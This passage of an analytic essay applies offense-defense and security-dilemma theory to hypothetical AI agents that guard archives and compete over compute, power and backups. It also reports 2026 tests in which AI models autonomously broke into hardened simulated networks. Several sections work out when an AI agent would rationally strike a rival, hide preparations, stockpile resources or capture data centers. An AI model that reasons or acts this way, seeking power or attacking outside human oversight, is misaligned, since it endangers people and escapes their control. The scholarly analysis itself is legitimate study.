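attacker's chance of winning = A / (A + D),

where A is what the attacker spends and D is what the defender spends. An attacker that spends three times as much as the defender wins 75 percent of the time. The answer is the same for $3 against $1 as for $3 billion against $1 billion, so the formula assumes that only the ratio matters.

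*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) challenged the assumption that the balance stays the same as both sides spend more. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones had proposed that if a state must spend $3 million on attack to beat $1 million of defense, the balance is 3:1. That implies $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million. But a wall along a whole border is far more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk around the shorter wall. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of its cost, and in 1940 Germany went around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

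They therefore write the contest success function in a more general form, E[S] = F(A, D), where S is any measure of the attacker's success and E[S] is its expected value. They then let both investments, A and D, grow together. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, this growth favors the attacker at first and the defender later.

In an example of the invasion model, a border has ten crossing points, each with room for at most one unit of force, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly. The attacker fills as many points as it can. If each side has one unit in total, the defender has only 0.1 units at each point, and 0.8 units get through after losses. If each side has two or three units, 1.2 units get through. With four units each, 0.8 units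 get through. With five, the defender has half a unit at each point and the attacker can't bring more than one against it, so nothing gets through.

### A hundred flaws

The cyber model counts zero-days, meaning flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. In a simplified version, a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. The defender patches every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. Each flaw has probability p(1 − p) of being usable, so the attacker has 100p(1 − p) usable flaws on average.

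| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (p) | Usable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 1% |

The middle column agrees with Garfinkel and Dafoe's own formula. They measure effort so that one unit finds one flaw on average, and the attacker's expected haul from N flaws is

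E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

With N = 100 and A = D = 100p, this is 100p(1 − p).

Under this formula, the same software can be offense-dominant when both sides search it lightly and defense-dominant when both search it thoroughly. When each side has found 10 flaws, the attacker can expect 9 usable ones. If the attacker finds one more, the defender has to find about eight more to bring the number back to 9. When each side has found 90, the attacker can again expect 9, but the defender can offset an extra discovery with about a ninth of the attacker's effort.

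The right-hand column is worse for the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe measure success by the expected number of flaws, but an intruder may need only one. The defender's chance of keeping the attacker out hardly improves until both sides find nearly everything. Even at p = 0.99, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of finding a way in. The archive agent, which could accept only a 1 percent chance of losing its archive in a century, would have to find about 9,999 of every 10,000 flaws to stay within that limit in a single contest of this kind. In the original model, a defender with 100 units of effort finds all 100 flaws and is perfectly safe, but when finding each flaw is a matter of probability, the defender can approach perfect safety but never reach it.

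However, an attacker often has to get through several layers of defense. If it has a 63 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in each of three separate layers, it gets through all three only about 25 percent of the time. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) includes both points among the standard arguments about cyber conflict: attackers need only one success, and attackers must penetrate all defenses. Which is closer to the truth depends on how an agent builds its systems.

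Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody introduces new flaws during the search, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. The first assumption is doubtful for AI agents, because two agents that run the same model or use the same search tools will tend to find the same flaws. This overlap favors the defender, which will already have patched much of what the attacker finds. The second assumption makes defense look easier than it is, because real software keeps changing. An agent that rewrites its own code every day may never run out of flaws for either side to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe think better search tools would decisively favor defense only if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

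Some kinds of attack don't become harder as both sides invest more. The advantage passes to the defender only if, at some level of investment, it can cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship can do this against missiles, because its interceptors would start to get in each other's way. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor works 90 percent of the time, then on average one missile gets through out of ten, and a hundred out of a thousand. Defensive drones may be different, because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. An AI agent could therefore have an advantage in defending its software while becoming steadily less able to protect its power lines.

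### When one agent starts first

These models let both sides invest before the contest begins, but AI agents may become capable at different times. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built their Lag-Attack-Defense model around this difference in timing to study whether one superintelligent system would come to dominate or several would coexist.

In the model, a leading agent gains the ability to plan an attack or a defense. A second agent gains the same ability after a delay, the lag. The leader immediately starts to prepare an attack, and the second agent starts to prepare a defense as soon as it can. The leader prevails if

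attack time < lag + defense time.

The time each agent takes to become capable in the first place doesn't appear, because it is the same for both and cancels out.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two numerical cases, described here in days, though their argument doesn't depend on the unit of time. In the first, the rival lags the leader by an average of 60 days, an attack takes 6 days to prepare, and a defense takes 3. The leader can attack on day 6, but the rival won't have a defense until around day 63, so the leader's probability of prevailing is close to 1. In the second, the lag averages 15 days, an attack takes 30, and a defense takes 3. The rival has a defense around day 18, about twelve days before the attack is ready, and the leader's probability of prevailing is about 0.003.

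The second figure is so low partly because the example assumes little uncertainty. The standard deviation is 3 days for both the lag and the attack time, and 1 day for the defense time. If it were 10 days for the lag and the attack time, the leader's chance would be about 20 percent. Nobody has measured any of these times for AI agents, so the model is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting who would win.

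Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax some of the basic version's assumptions, namely that there are two agents, that each knows whether it is ahead, and that the leader always attacks while the other always defends. When an agent isn't sure that it leads, it has less reason to attack and more reason to defend. Additional rivals have the same effect, because an agent that wants to dominate has to defeat all of them. If it had an independent 95 percent chance of defeating each of ten rivals, it would defeat all ten only about 60 percent of the time.

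Other assumptions remain throughout. Both agents need the same time for each task, these times alone decide who wins, the agents don't bargain or observe each other's choices, and they meet only once. An attack is also assumed to permanently disable a rival that has no defense, and a finished defense to work against every later attack. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with the example of the 100 flaws, in which even a very thorough defender usually misses something. But a defender might not have to start from nothing, because tools that automatically find and patch flaws could exist before the second agent does. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend developing such tools for this reason.

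The model is also about agents that seek power, whereas the security dilemma concerns agents that would be content with what they have. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let the leader choose, it attacks if the expected value of attacking exceeds the value of leaving its rival alone. Rearranged, their condition says that it attacks if its chance of winning is greater than

(value of peace − value of a failed attack) / (value of victory − value of a failed attack).

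Suppose the archive agent values each outcome by the chance that its archive survives: 97 percent if the agent leaves the rival alone, 99 percent if it attacks and wins, and 60 percent if it attacks and fails. It should attack only if it is about 95 percent sure of winning. Now suppose it comes to fear the rival and thinks its archive has only a 70 percent chance of surviving if it leaves the rival alone. The threshold drops to about 26 percent, although the agent's goal hasn't changed.

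### Which features of AI agents help the attacker?

Most writing on cyber conflict has leaned towards the view that attackers have the advantage, though there is no consensus. Lohn collected nine arguments for the attacker and nine for the defender from this literature and considered how AI might affect each. He gives no single answer because he expects AI to strengthen some arguments, weaken others and leave some unchanged. He calls these assessments preliminary.

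Those arguments are about people and their organizations, and some would be weaker for AI agents. One is that defenders have more bureaucracy than attackers, but a single agent in charge of its own systems might have none. Another is that attackers are illegitimate, but this matters little under anarchy, where no court can punish them. But several of the technical arguments would still apply, and AI agents have some unusual features of their own.

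An agent can protect itself by making copies of itself, but this strongly favors defense only if one attack can't destroy every copy. Copies that run the same software may all have the same flaw, so an attack that exploits it could destroy them all.

Shared software also makes it easier to attack many agents at once. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, extra rivals protect one another because the attacker has to divide its resources and defeat each of them. But if ten rivals run the same operating system, the same flaw could open all ten, and the attacker can copy its tools with almost no extra effort. Their number then protects them much less, and might even give the attacker more reason to search for a flaw.

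Hidden backups mainly affect the incentive to strike first. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding each hidden site, it finds all five of a rival's sites about 59 percent of the time, but all twenty only about 12 percent of the time. An agent that expects some of its rival's backups to survive has less to gain from a surprise attack, particularly if a surviving backup could retaliate. Lohn lists the ease of finding targets as one argument that attackers have the advantage. This applies to a company with a public website, but an agent that doesn't serve the public could make itself much harder to find. However, that secrecy would also hide preparations for an attack, as it does with missile submarines.

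Speed is harder to judge, since faster agents would both attack and patch more quickly. In the second of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's cases, the defender had time to spare because the attack took 30 days. If both agents worked ten times faster, an attack would take 3 days and a defense 0.3. But the second agent's lag depends partly on when someone builds it, so it might still be 15 days. The leader would be ready to attack on day 3, and the rival wouldn't be protected until day 15.3. So a speed-up that helps both sides equally can turn near-certain failure for the leader into near-certain success. If the lag also shrank tenfold, the leader would still almost certainly fail.

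AI agents need electricity and hardware, which they can't copy. A rival that damages the only power line to a site can stop every program there, however secure the software is. Repairs would take days or months, depending on what has failed and whether spares are available. Generators and separate suppliers make such an attack harder, so an agent that feared one would try to secure them. Distance can also protect power lines in a way it can't protect software, because attacking them usually requires sending a person or machine to the site, unless the equipment is connected to a network.

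### What the 2026 cyber tests measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has some of the most recent evidence on how well AI systems attack. It builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which represented a small, weakly defended company network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had completed a much harder range.

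Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers hardened it and did not deliberately leave a way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started on a machine with network access but no login credentials for the company's systems. They had to recover a stored form of an administrator's password that would give them control of the research systems. They designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the protected services, and built or repaired their own tools.

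Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of 12 straight successes, so GPT-6.2 Astra may not always succeed. But the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two newer models is too large to be luck.

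GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Comparing $168 with five months of work does not establish that attack has an enormous advantage, because the five months went into designing a test as well as securing a network, and the $168 excludes what OpenAI spent on training the model. A defender can also use the same protection against many attackers. In terms of Garfinkel and Dafoe's function F(A, D), the three models give some idea of how success changes with A, the attacker's capability, but they all faced the same defense, D. To learn how much defense would offset an improvement in attack, the testers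 would have to vary the defender's resources too.

The range ran software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines, but no security team was watching, and neither a human nor an AI responded to the intrusion. Help Net Security lists other limits of the test. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines exposed to the outside.

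Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre draws the same distinction in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He says the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, though he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. Both can be right, because the models may be more skilled at attacking than the results show, even though they were not tested against a capable security team.

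The results therefore suggest that advanced AI agents can break into well-built networks that nobody is actively defending. They are weaker evidence about a contest between two such agents. An agent with access to GPT-6.2 Astra could pay to run the same attack on its own network, patch whatever let the model in, and repeat the process. If most attacks use the same few routes, a modest number of rounds might make the network much safer. But if each attack finds a new route, the defender is still near the top of the table of flaws, where another dollar helps the attacker more than the defender. Repeating the Zero Energy test after each round of patching would help distinguish these cases.

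An active defender would also have had time to notice the intrusion. An agent that checked its systems once a minute would make more than 900 checks during GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. If each check independently had a 0.5 percent chance of detecting the attack, the defender would have about a 99 percent chance of detecting it before the run ended. If the chance per check were 0.01 percent, the overall chance would be only about 9 percent. In practice the checks would not be independent, because an attacker that can fool one can probably fool the next.

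## Can the offense-defense balance be measured, and does the idea fit AI agents?

The models of software flaws and time lags assume that someone can work out the resources needed to mount an attack and to stop one. Political scientists have disagreed for forty years about whether anyone can do this even for states. Jack Levy, in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), found that writers had used the term "offense-defense balance" in incompatible senses: the ease of conquering territory, the characteristics of weapons, the resources an attacker needs to overcome a defender, and the incentive to strike first. He concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful in analysis.

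Nuclear missiles that carry several warheads each favor attack if the offense-defense balance means the incentive to strike first, but defense if it means the ease of conquest, because no army can occupy a country whose surviving missiles would destroy the invader's cities. Even writers who define the balance by the ease of conquest may disagree about the baseline. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, calls a period offense-dominant if conquest is easier than usual, while conceding that conquest is almost never easier than defense. If attackers normally have to outspend defenders five to one, and in some decade three to one is enough, Van Evera would call that decade offense-dominant, although defense is still cheaper.

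Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, answered such complaints with a ratio:

balance = cost of the forces the attacker needs to take the territory / cost of the defender's forces.

To estimate the ratio, an analyst has to name the two sides and the territory, and assume that each side uses its forces about as well as it could. Glaser and Kaufmann thought critics had exaggerated how hard this is. Other scholars still use their scheme. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, applied it to Taiwan's defense against China and concluded that drones can help, provided that Taiwan buys them cheaply, can keep producing them and changes how its forces fight. That is useful to a defense ministry, but the ratio would differ depending on how many of these conditions Taiwan met.

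### Weapons and the people who use them

Stephen Biddle made those conditions central in *Rebuilding the Foundations of Offense-Defense Theory* (2001), arguing that how commanders use their forces matters more than what those forces consist of. In an example from Van Evera's own history, Stalin moved most of the Red Army out of strong defensive positions and into newly seized territory further west between 1939 and 1941. The move involved no new weapons, but it left the army better placed to attack Germany and far more vulnerable to a German attack.

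Glaser and Kaufmann answer this by assuming competent opponents, which separates the balance from an enemy's blunders. The drawback is that attackers often win because of blunders. AI agents might fit the assumption better than armies do, since an agent could rehearse attacks on copies of its own systems thousands of times. But even the hardened Zero Energy range had a configuration error that helped the attacking models.

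Keir Lieber disputed that technology shifts the balance as the theory claims. According to an Air University Press review of a book that collects the debate, he thought judgments about whether a weapon's use is offensive or defensive were subjective and inaccurate. Jervis's criterion of mobility would make railways offensive, for example, but Van Evera credits them with strengthening defense in the First World War, because defenders could rush reinforcements to any threatened point while invaders couldn't use the defenders' lines. Mass armies also helped attackers in the 1790s, by sweeping past border forts, but helped defenders in 1914, once they were large enough to cover a whole frontier.

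Van Evera answers that the balance depends not only on technology but also on military doctrine, geography, the popularity of governments, and diplomacy, including whether neutral states come to a victim's aid. Richard Betts, another critic in the collection, called the result a "gross megavariable". Defining the balance by technology alone leads to wrong conclusions about railways, but if the theory's defenders include everything that makes conquest easy, they can nearly always find some factor that explains a war after it has happened.

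### Testing the theory on past wars

Van Evera tested offense-defense theory on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States. For Europe, he estimated whether offense or defense had the advantage in each period, which one the great powers' leaders thought had it, and how much the great powers fought.

| Period | Who had the advantage | Who leaders thought had it | War among great powers |
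|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–45 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

He concluded that war correlates weakly with the real offense-defense balance and very strongly with the perceived balance. The two columns differ only in the row for 1890–1918, so the contrast depends entirely on that period. This partly supports the critics who say the theory relies too heavily on the First World War.

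Excluding the undecided period before 1792, three of the remaining seven periods saw little war, and they are exactly the three in which leaders thought defenders had the advantage. If three "defenders" labels were assigned to the seven periods at random, the chance of matching the three peaceful ones would be 1 in 35. In the column for the real balance, four "defenders" labels cover the three peaceful periods and one violent one, which would happen by chance 4 times in 35. These odds assume random labels, but Van Evera chose where each period begins and ends and made the estimates himself, knowing which periods had been violent. For 1856–71, for example, he thought some military factors favored attackers and others favored defenders, and he gave attackers the advantage because Britain had become isolationist and Russia had lost interest in keeping the balance among the western powers.

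Van Evera argued that defense had the advantage in China until about 550 BCE. Mass infantry then replaced chariots, rulers introduced conscription, and armies grew to hundreds of thousands of men. Wars that had followed a code of conduct became almost constant, and armies massacred their prisoners. As evidence that attack had become easier, he cited the fall in the number of independent states from two hundred in the eighth century BCE to seven in the late fifth and one in the late third. This evidence is partly circular, because the conquests that show attack was easy are also the wars the theory is supposed to explain. Van Evera himself rated the Chinese test as weak, but his reason was that too little is known about the society to rule out other causes.

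He rated most of the American test as weak too. The United States, protected by two oceans, fought other great powers three times in two centuries, while Britain, France, Russia and Germany averaged five by his count. But America's democratic government or its lack of borders with other great powers could explain its fewer wars equally well. He considered the European test fairly strong because he knew of no other theory that explained the timing of the wars.

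In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, James Fearon argued that the hypothesis deserved a more systematic test than the "back-of-the-envelope" one in Van Evera's dissertation. He also questioned its logic, because if conquest is easy, losing a war may mean losing everything, which should make states more careful about starting one. Van Evera agreed that the deduction was sound, but replied that very few policymakers in history had reasoned that way.

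Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005) systematically tested the theory in *Offense-Defense Theory*. They counted wars and militarized disputes (confrontations in which states threaten or use force) across the international system over time. They then used event-count models, a kind of regression for the number of events in each period, to test whether shifts in the offense-defense balance predicted the counts, and whether the theory predicted them better than other theories of war did. The results cast doubt on the theory, while some of its rivals had important explanatory power. Nilsson (2012), in *Offense–Defense Balance, War Duration, and the Security Dilemma*, also found evidence against the theory, using wars from 1817 to 1992. He concluded that arms races and fear of aggression should be milder under offense dominance than the theory's supporters assume.

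A supporter could object that a system-wide test has to give every state the same balance at any one time, whereas Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio applies to a particular pair of states, so averaging over pairs could hide a real effect. But anyone who makes this objection also has to give up much of Van Evera's European evidence, because he too gave the whole continent one score per period. The statistical results seem to be strong evidence against the claim that a general balance governs how much war there is, and weaker evidence against claims about particular rivals.

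### Real and believed advantages

The theory's predictions about outcomes, such as who wins and how quickly, depend on the real offense-defense balance. Its predictions about decisions depend on the balance an actor believes exists, because that belief affects whether the actor builds up its forces, strikes first, hides its plans or refuses an agreement. Van Evera lists ten dangers of this sort that arise when conquest is easy, and argues that all ten arise equally when leaders only think it is.

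Leaders' beliefs about the offense-defense balance can differ from the actual balance for a long time. After 1945 nuclear weapons made conquest among great powers practically impossible, but Van Evera thinks American and Soviet leaders understood this only slowly, and so competed much harder than they needed to. Overestimating defense is dangerous too. In the late 1930s British, French and Soviet leaders underestimated how well German armor could attack. This made them less likely to strike early in a crisis, but it also made German expansion look less frightening, so they were slow to unite against it, which gave Hitler an opportunity to attack.

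AI agents could also disagree about the offense-defense balance, so to predict a rival's next move, an agent needs to know the rival's estimate as well as its own. If one agent thinks a network attack would fail but its rival thinks it would succeed, the first agent should still expect the rival to prepare for one.

Even with an accurate and shared estimate of the balance, a greater offensive advantage might not always make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and they can deter it with few arms. Their welfare falls as attacking gets easier, but beyond some point it rises again.

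### What would an attacker take?

Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio includes the cost of taking territory, but an attacker could have several different aims at an AI agent's sites, each with its own cost. It might want to run its own programs on the victim's processors, erase what the victim guards, cut off the victim's power, or copy the victim's software and leave everything in place.

Suppose an agent has ten sites and spends $1 million protecting each, and a rival needs $2 million to break into any one of them. If the rival wants just one site, it spends $2 million against defenses that cost $10 million, because the defender couldn't know which site to protect. The ratio of attack spending to defense spending is 1:5, which strongly favors attack. If the rival wants to erase every copy of an archive, it has to take all ten sites for $20 million, and the ratio becomes 2:1, which favors defense.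 But if all ten sites run the same software, tools made for one work on the rest, so the cost of taking them all could fall towards $2 million, and attack would have the advantage for both aims.

Van Evera also distinguishes attacks that take and hold territory from attacks that do neither. Most evidence about AI and cyberattacks concerns breaking into systems. The models that completed Zero Energy didn't have to keep control of the network while its owner tried to remove them, so the test doesn't show whether they could.

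Captured hardware would probably be easier to hold than a captured country. Van Evera thinks cheap rifles, mortars and mines have made conquest harder since about 1800, because they let ordinary people fight guerrilla wars. A data center has no population to resist an occupier, and its processors could be working for the attacker within minutes, including on its next conquest. Van Evera calls resources "cumulative" when small gains lead to larger ones, and sees this as the basic reason that easy conquest makes states compete so hard. A captured data center still needs electricity and repairs, though, and whoever supplies them could refuse.

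### Who counts as one side?

Calculating the ratio requires identifying an attacker and a defender. This is usually easy with states but harder with AI agents, because an agent can copy itself or merge with another, and a developer can retrain it to pursue a different goal.

A thousand copies of one agent might run in different data centers. If they share a goal and would pool their resources when one of them is attacked, a rival faces a single opponent with a thousand sites. If each copy would defend only its own archive, the rival faces a thousand small opponents, which also have reason to worry about one another. The denominator of the ratio differs by a factor of a thousand between these cases, even if the software and hardware are identical.

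It seems reasonable to count a group of agents as one side if they would defend themselves together. But a rival has to predict whether they would, and can get it wrong. States have the same problem with alliances. In August 1939, Hitler assured his generals that the West would not intervene to defend Poland, and so misjudged how many countries he would have to fight.

Van Evera counts subversion as a form of attack. In 1792 revolutionary France and Austria each feared that the other might subvert it, and both became more aggressive. Altering a rival AI agent's goal would be an extreme form of subversion. The attacker would gain everything the rival controls without capturing any sites, leaving one side instead of two. Counting surviving agents, as Van Evera counted Chinese states, would measure the offense-defense balance poorly, because the number could also fall if two agents merged willingly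 or rise if one made copies of itself.

### Several routes of attack

Corsi and colleagues observe that the same AI system can favor attack in one domain and defense in another. Does this rule out an overall balance? For a given pair of agents and a given aim, it may not. Suppose an attacker can defeat an agent through its network, its power supply or its hardware suppliers, and that any one of these is enough. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be what the attacker must spend on each route for every dollar the defender spends guarding it. The attacker will choose the cheapest route, so a sensible defender makes all three equally expensive. The overall ratio is then

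R = 1 / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + 1/r₃).

If the ratios are 4 for the network, 0.5 for power and 2 for suppliers, then to make every route cost an attacker $1 million, the defender has to spend $250,000 on its network, $2 million on its power supply and $500,000 on its suppliers, or $2.75 million in total. Although defense has the advantage on two of the three routes, the overall ratio is about 0.36, lower than for the weakest route alone, because the defender has to pay to protect all three.

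The formula assumes that each ratio stays the same as spending grows, but Garfinkel and Dafoe's formal model gives reason to doubt this. It also requires a complete list of routes. If there is a fourth route that the defender doesn't know about, the defender has spent nothing on it, and an attacker who finds it may need very little money. An estimate based on known routes is therefore at best an upper limit on the cost of an attack.

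Economic means are the hardest to include. An agent that buys all the electricity in a region hasn't attacked anyone, but its neighbors may stop working. Van Evera mentions a proposal by Jitsuo Tsuchiyama to treat this as a separate "prosperity dilemma", in which the measures one state takes to get richer make another poorer. For AI agents the two dilemmas would overlap, because the electricity that makes one agent more productive is the same electricity another needs to keep running.

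Estimates can also go out of date. Suppose a test takes eight months to design and run, and shows a ratio of 2:1 in favor of defense. If the cost of the attack halves every four months while defense costs stay the same, a ratio that was accurate when work began is 1:2 by the time the test is finished. If defense gets cheaper at the same rate, the ratio doesn't change. Testers therefore need to follow both trends, and AISI's mistaken forecast about Zero Energy shows how hard it is to predict even one.

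### Does the balance change at all?

If tests can't keep up, history might be a better guide. Maxwell Tabarrok argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that the historical record is reassuring about whether an AI could invent weapons that would let it overpower humanity. Part of his evidence was a graph of deaths in war over several centuries, which shows no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. A plausible explanation is that an attacker inventing a new weapon should expect others to copy it, so it has a strong reason to develop a defense as well.

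A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in war don't measure the balance. Offense-defense theory predicts more wars when attack is easy but longer wars when defense is strong, as in 1914–18, so a shift in either direction could raise or lower the death rate. Changes in territory might be a better measure, and they suggest a different history. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, while the four largest political units of 100,000 years ago almost certainly controlled far less than 1 percent. But territory is also an imperfect measure, because states can grow through settlement and better administration. Death rates would be useless for AI agents, because one agent could destroy another without killing anyone.

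The reply's other main objection is more damaging to Tabarrok's conclusion. If a group is conquered during a brief period of offensive advantage, a later return to the normal balance doesn't help it. A temporary advantage also gives its owner a reason to hurry. The objection applies directly to AI agents, and software makes Tabarrok's mechanism weaker. An agent that finds a flaw in a program it shares with its rivals can quietly patch its own copy before attacking theirs. The patch protects it from its own weapon with almost no effort and leaves its rivals no safer. After the attack, the survivors may patch the flaw too, so the mechanism can protect them but not the first victims.

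*You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay from the blog The Course Correct that the Effective Altruism Forum republished, argues that each pair of opponents has two balances, one for each direction of attack. Tabarrok and his critic both write as if there were only one balance, or one per pair. In the essay's example, Countryland must spend three times as much to attack Nationplace as Nationplace spends on defense, a ratio of 3:1. But Nationplace can attack Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland spends on defense, a ratio of 1:6. Multiplying the two gives a compound balance of 1:2. Countryland is bad at attacking but even worse at defending, so if war seems likely it may prefer to attack first, even though Nationplace is well defended.

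The essay then adds a third country. Countryland builds walls that improve its compound balance with Nationplace to 3:1. The walls would also keep a disease from spreading back across the border, which makes it safer for Stateground to use biological weapons against Countryland. The compound balance between those two drops to 1:50. The essay tries combining the two figures with a geometric mean, which gives about 1:4, an advantage for attack. It calls the choice of method an open question, and that choice can determine whether the system as a whole looks dangerous or safe. The ordinary average of 3 and 1/50 is about 1.5, an advantage for defense.

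Something similar could happen when AI agents stockpile resources. As long as several agents depend on the same electricity grid, none of them can disable it without harming itself. An agent that builds its own generators, perhaps only to survive outages, no longer has that reason to leave the grid alone. It can then attack its neighbors more easily, even though generators aren't considered weapons.

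### What the theory can do without a single balance

Statements such as "AI favors offense" are open to these objections because they don't specify the pair of agents, the aim or the route. Nobody can place AI agents in general in one of Jervis's four worlds, or use a general balance to forecast how often they would fight. Even for states, Van Evera had little evidence for that kind of forecast, and the later statistics went against it.

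The security dilemma can arise without a measurable offense-defense balance. One agent's generators and spare compute can make another less safe even if neither can measure the danger. Whether other agents can tell what those resources are for is a separate question from how well an attack would work. An agent can often judge how much it could lose from misplaced trust by counting the backups it could restore from.

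An agent can also make narrow comparisons, even though it can't learn the overall balance between itself and the world. For example, it can find out whether moving a backup offline makes its archive harder for a particular rival to erase, or whether its last round of patches made the same attack harder to carry out. It can also consider how its rival would answer those questions, since the rival will act on its own answers even if they are wrong.

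## When does defensive accumulation set off a spiral?

Suppose two AI agents each guard an archive with 100 units of compute, and one doubles its compute to 200. The other sees the increase but can't tell what it is for. It can buy another 100 units or hold back. Political scientists have two accounts of how conflicts start, and they imply opposite choices for this agent.

### Matching or holding back

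Jervis described both accounts in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In each, a state adopts a policy expecting it to make an opponent more cooperative, but the policy has the opposite effect. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, course notes on the book, compares the two.

In the spiral model, the two sides have only minor differences. One makes threats or builds up its forces, expecting the other to become more careful. Instead, this frightens or angers the other, which prepares to fight harder. The first side concludes that its measures were too mild and adds to them, although the remedy is conciliation.

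In the deterrence model, one side is greedy. The other side makes concessions, expecting to satisfy it, but the greedy side sees them as weakness and demands more. When the other side finally threatens to fight, the greedy side doesn't believe the threat and goes too far. The remedy is for the other side to be firm from the start.

The best response to an agent that doubles its compute depends on why it did so. If it was frightened, matching the increase gives it a new reason for fear, and it will probably buy more. If it was greedy, holding back leaves it with twice its neighbor's compute and the impression that nobody will resist.

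The second agent therefore has to weigh the two possibilities. Suppose these are its archive's chances of survival:

| | It matches | It holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **The other agent is frightened** | 80% | 95% |
| **The other agent is greedy** | 70% | 30% |

With these figures, the agent should hold back if it puts the chance that the other agent is greedy below about 27 percent. The observer in the earlier Bayesian example, who put the chance of hostility at 11 percent after seeing a stockpile, should hold back. If trusting a greedy agent meant losing the archive for certain, the threshold would drop to about 18 percent.

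States have sometimes mistaken fear for aggression. At the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression. On that reasoning, any Soviet objection proved that the Soviet Union was aggressive. Jervis attributes this error to failures of empathy. An actor assumes that others know it is harmless, so it can't see their reaction as fear. But he adds that people who are very alert to the security dilemma tend to make the opposite mistake and see aggression as fear. The British, partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War, thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances.

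MIT OpenCourseWare also lists conditions that make concessions more dangerous. One is that the resources are cumulative, so whoever gets them can use them to take more. Compute fits that description well. Another is that the opponent is an aggressor and knows it, since it will then assume that its victim knows too and is conceding out of weakness. Conciliation may be safer with aggressors that don't see themselves as aggressors.

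*Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (Glaser, 1992) argued that the spiral and deterrence models leave out some kinds of opponent. Greed and insecurity are separate characteristics, so a state can have both. The deterrence model assumes that a greedy state feels secure, so firmness seems harmless. If the agent that doubled its compute is both greedy and insecure, a rival that matches the increase to avoid tempting it will alarm it instead.

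The second agent may have a better option than either, which is to spend the money on offline backups and patches. These would make its archive harder to destroy without giving it more capacity to attack. They would discourage a greedy agent and shouldn't alarm a frightened one, so they are also a sensible choice when the agent doesn't know which kind it faces. Glaser notes that uncertainty about the opponent can lead to the same policies as an opponent that is both greedy and insecure. But this option works only with defenses that other agents can recognize as defenses, which excludes additional general-purpose compute.

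### Richardson's equations

How far will matching go once it starts? The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker, began describing the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the pair for which he is best known:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

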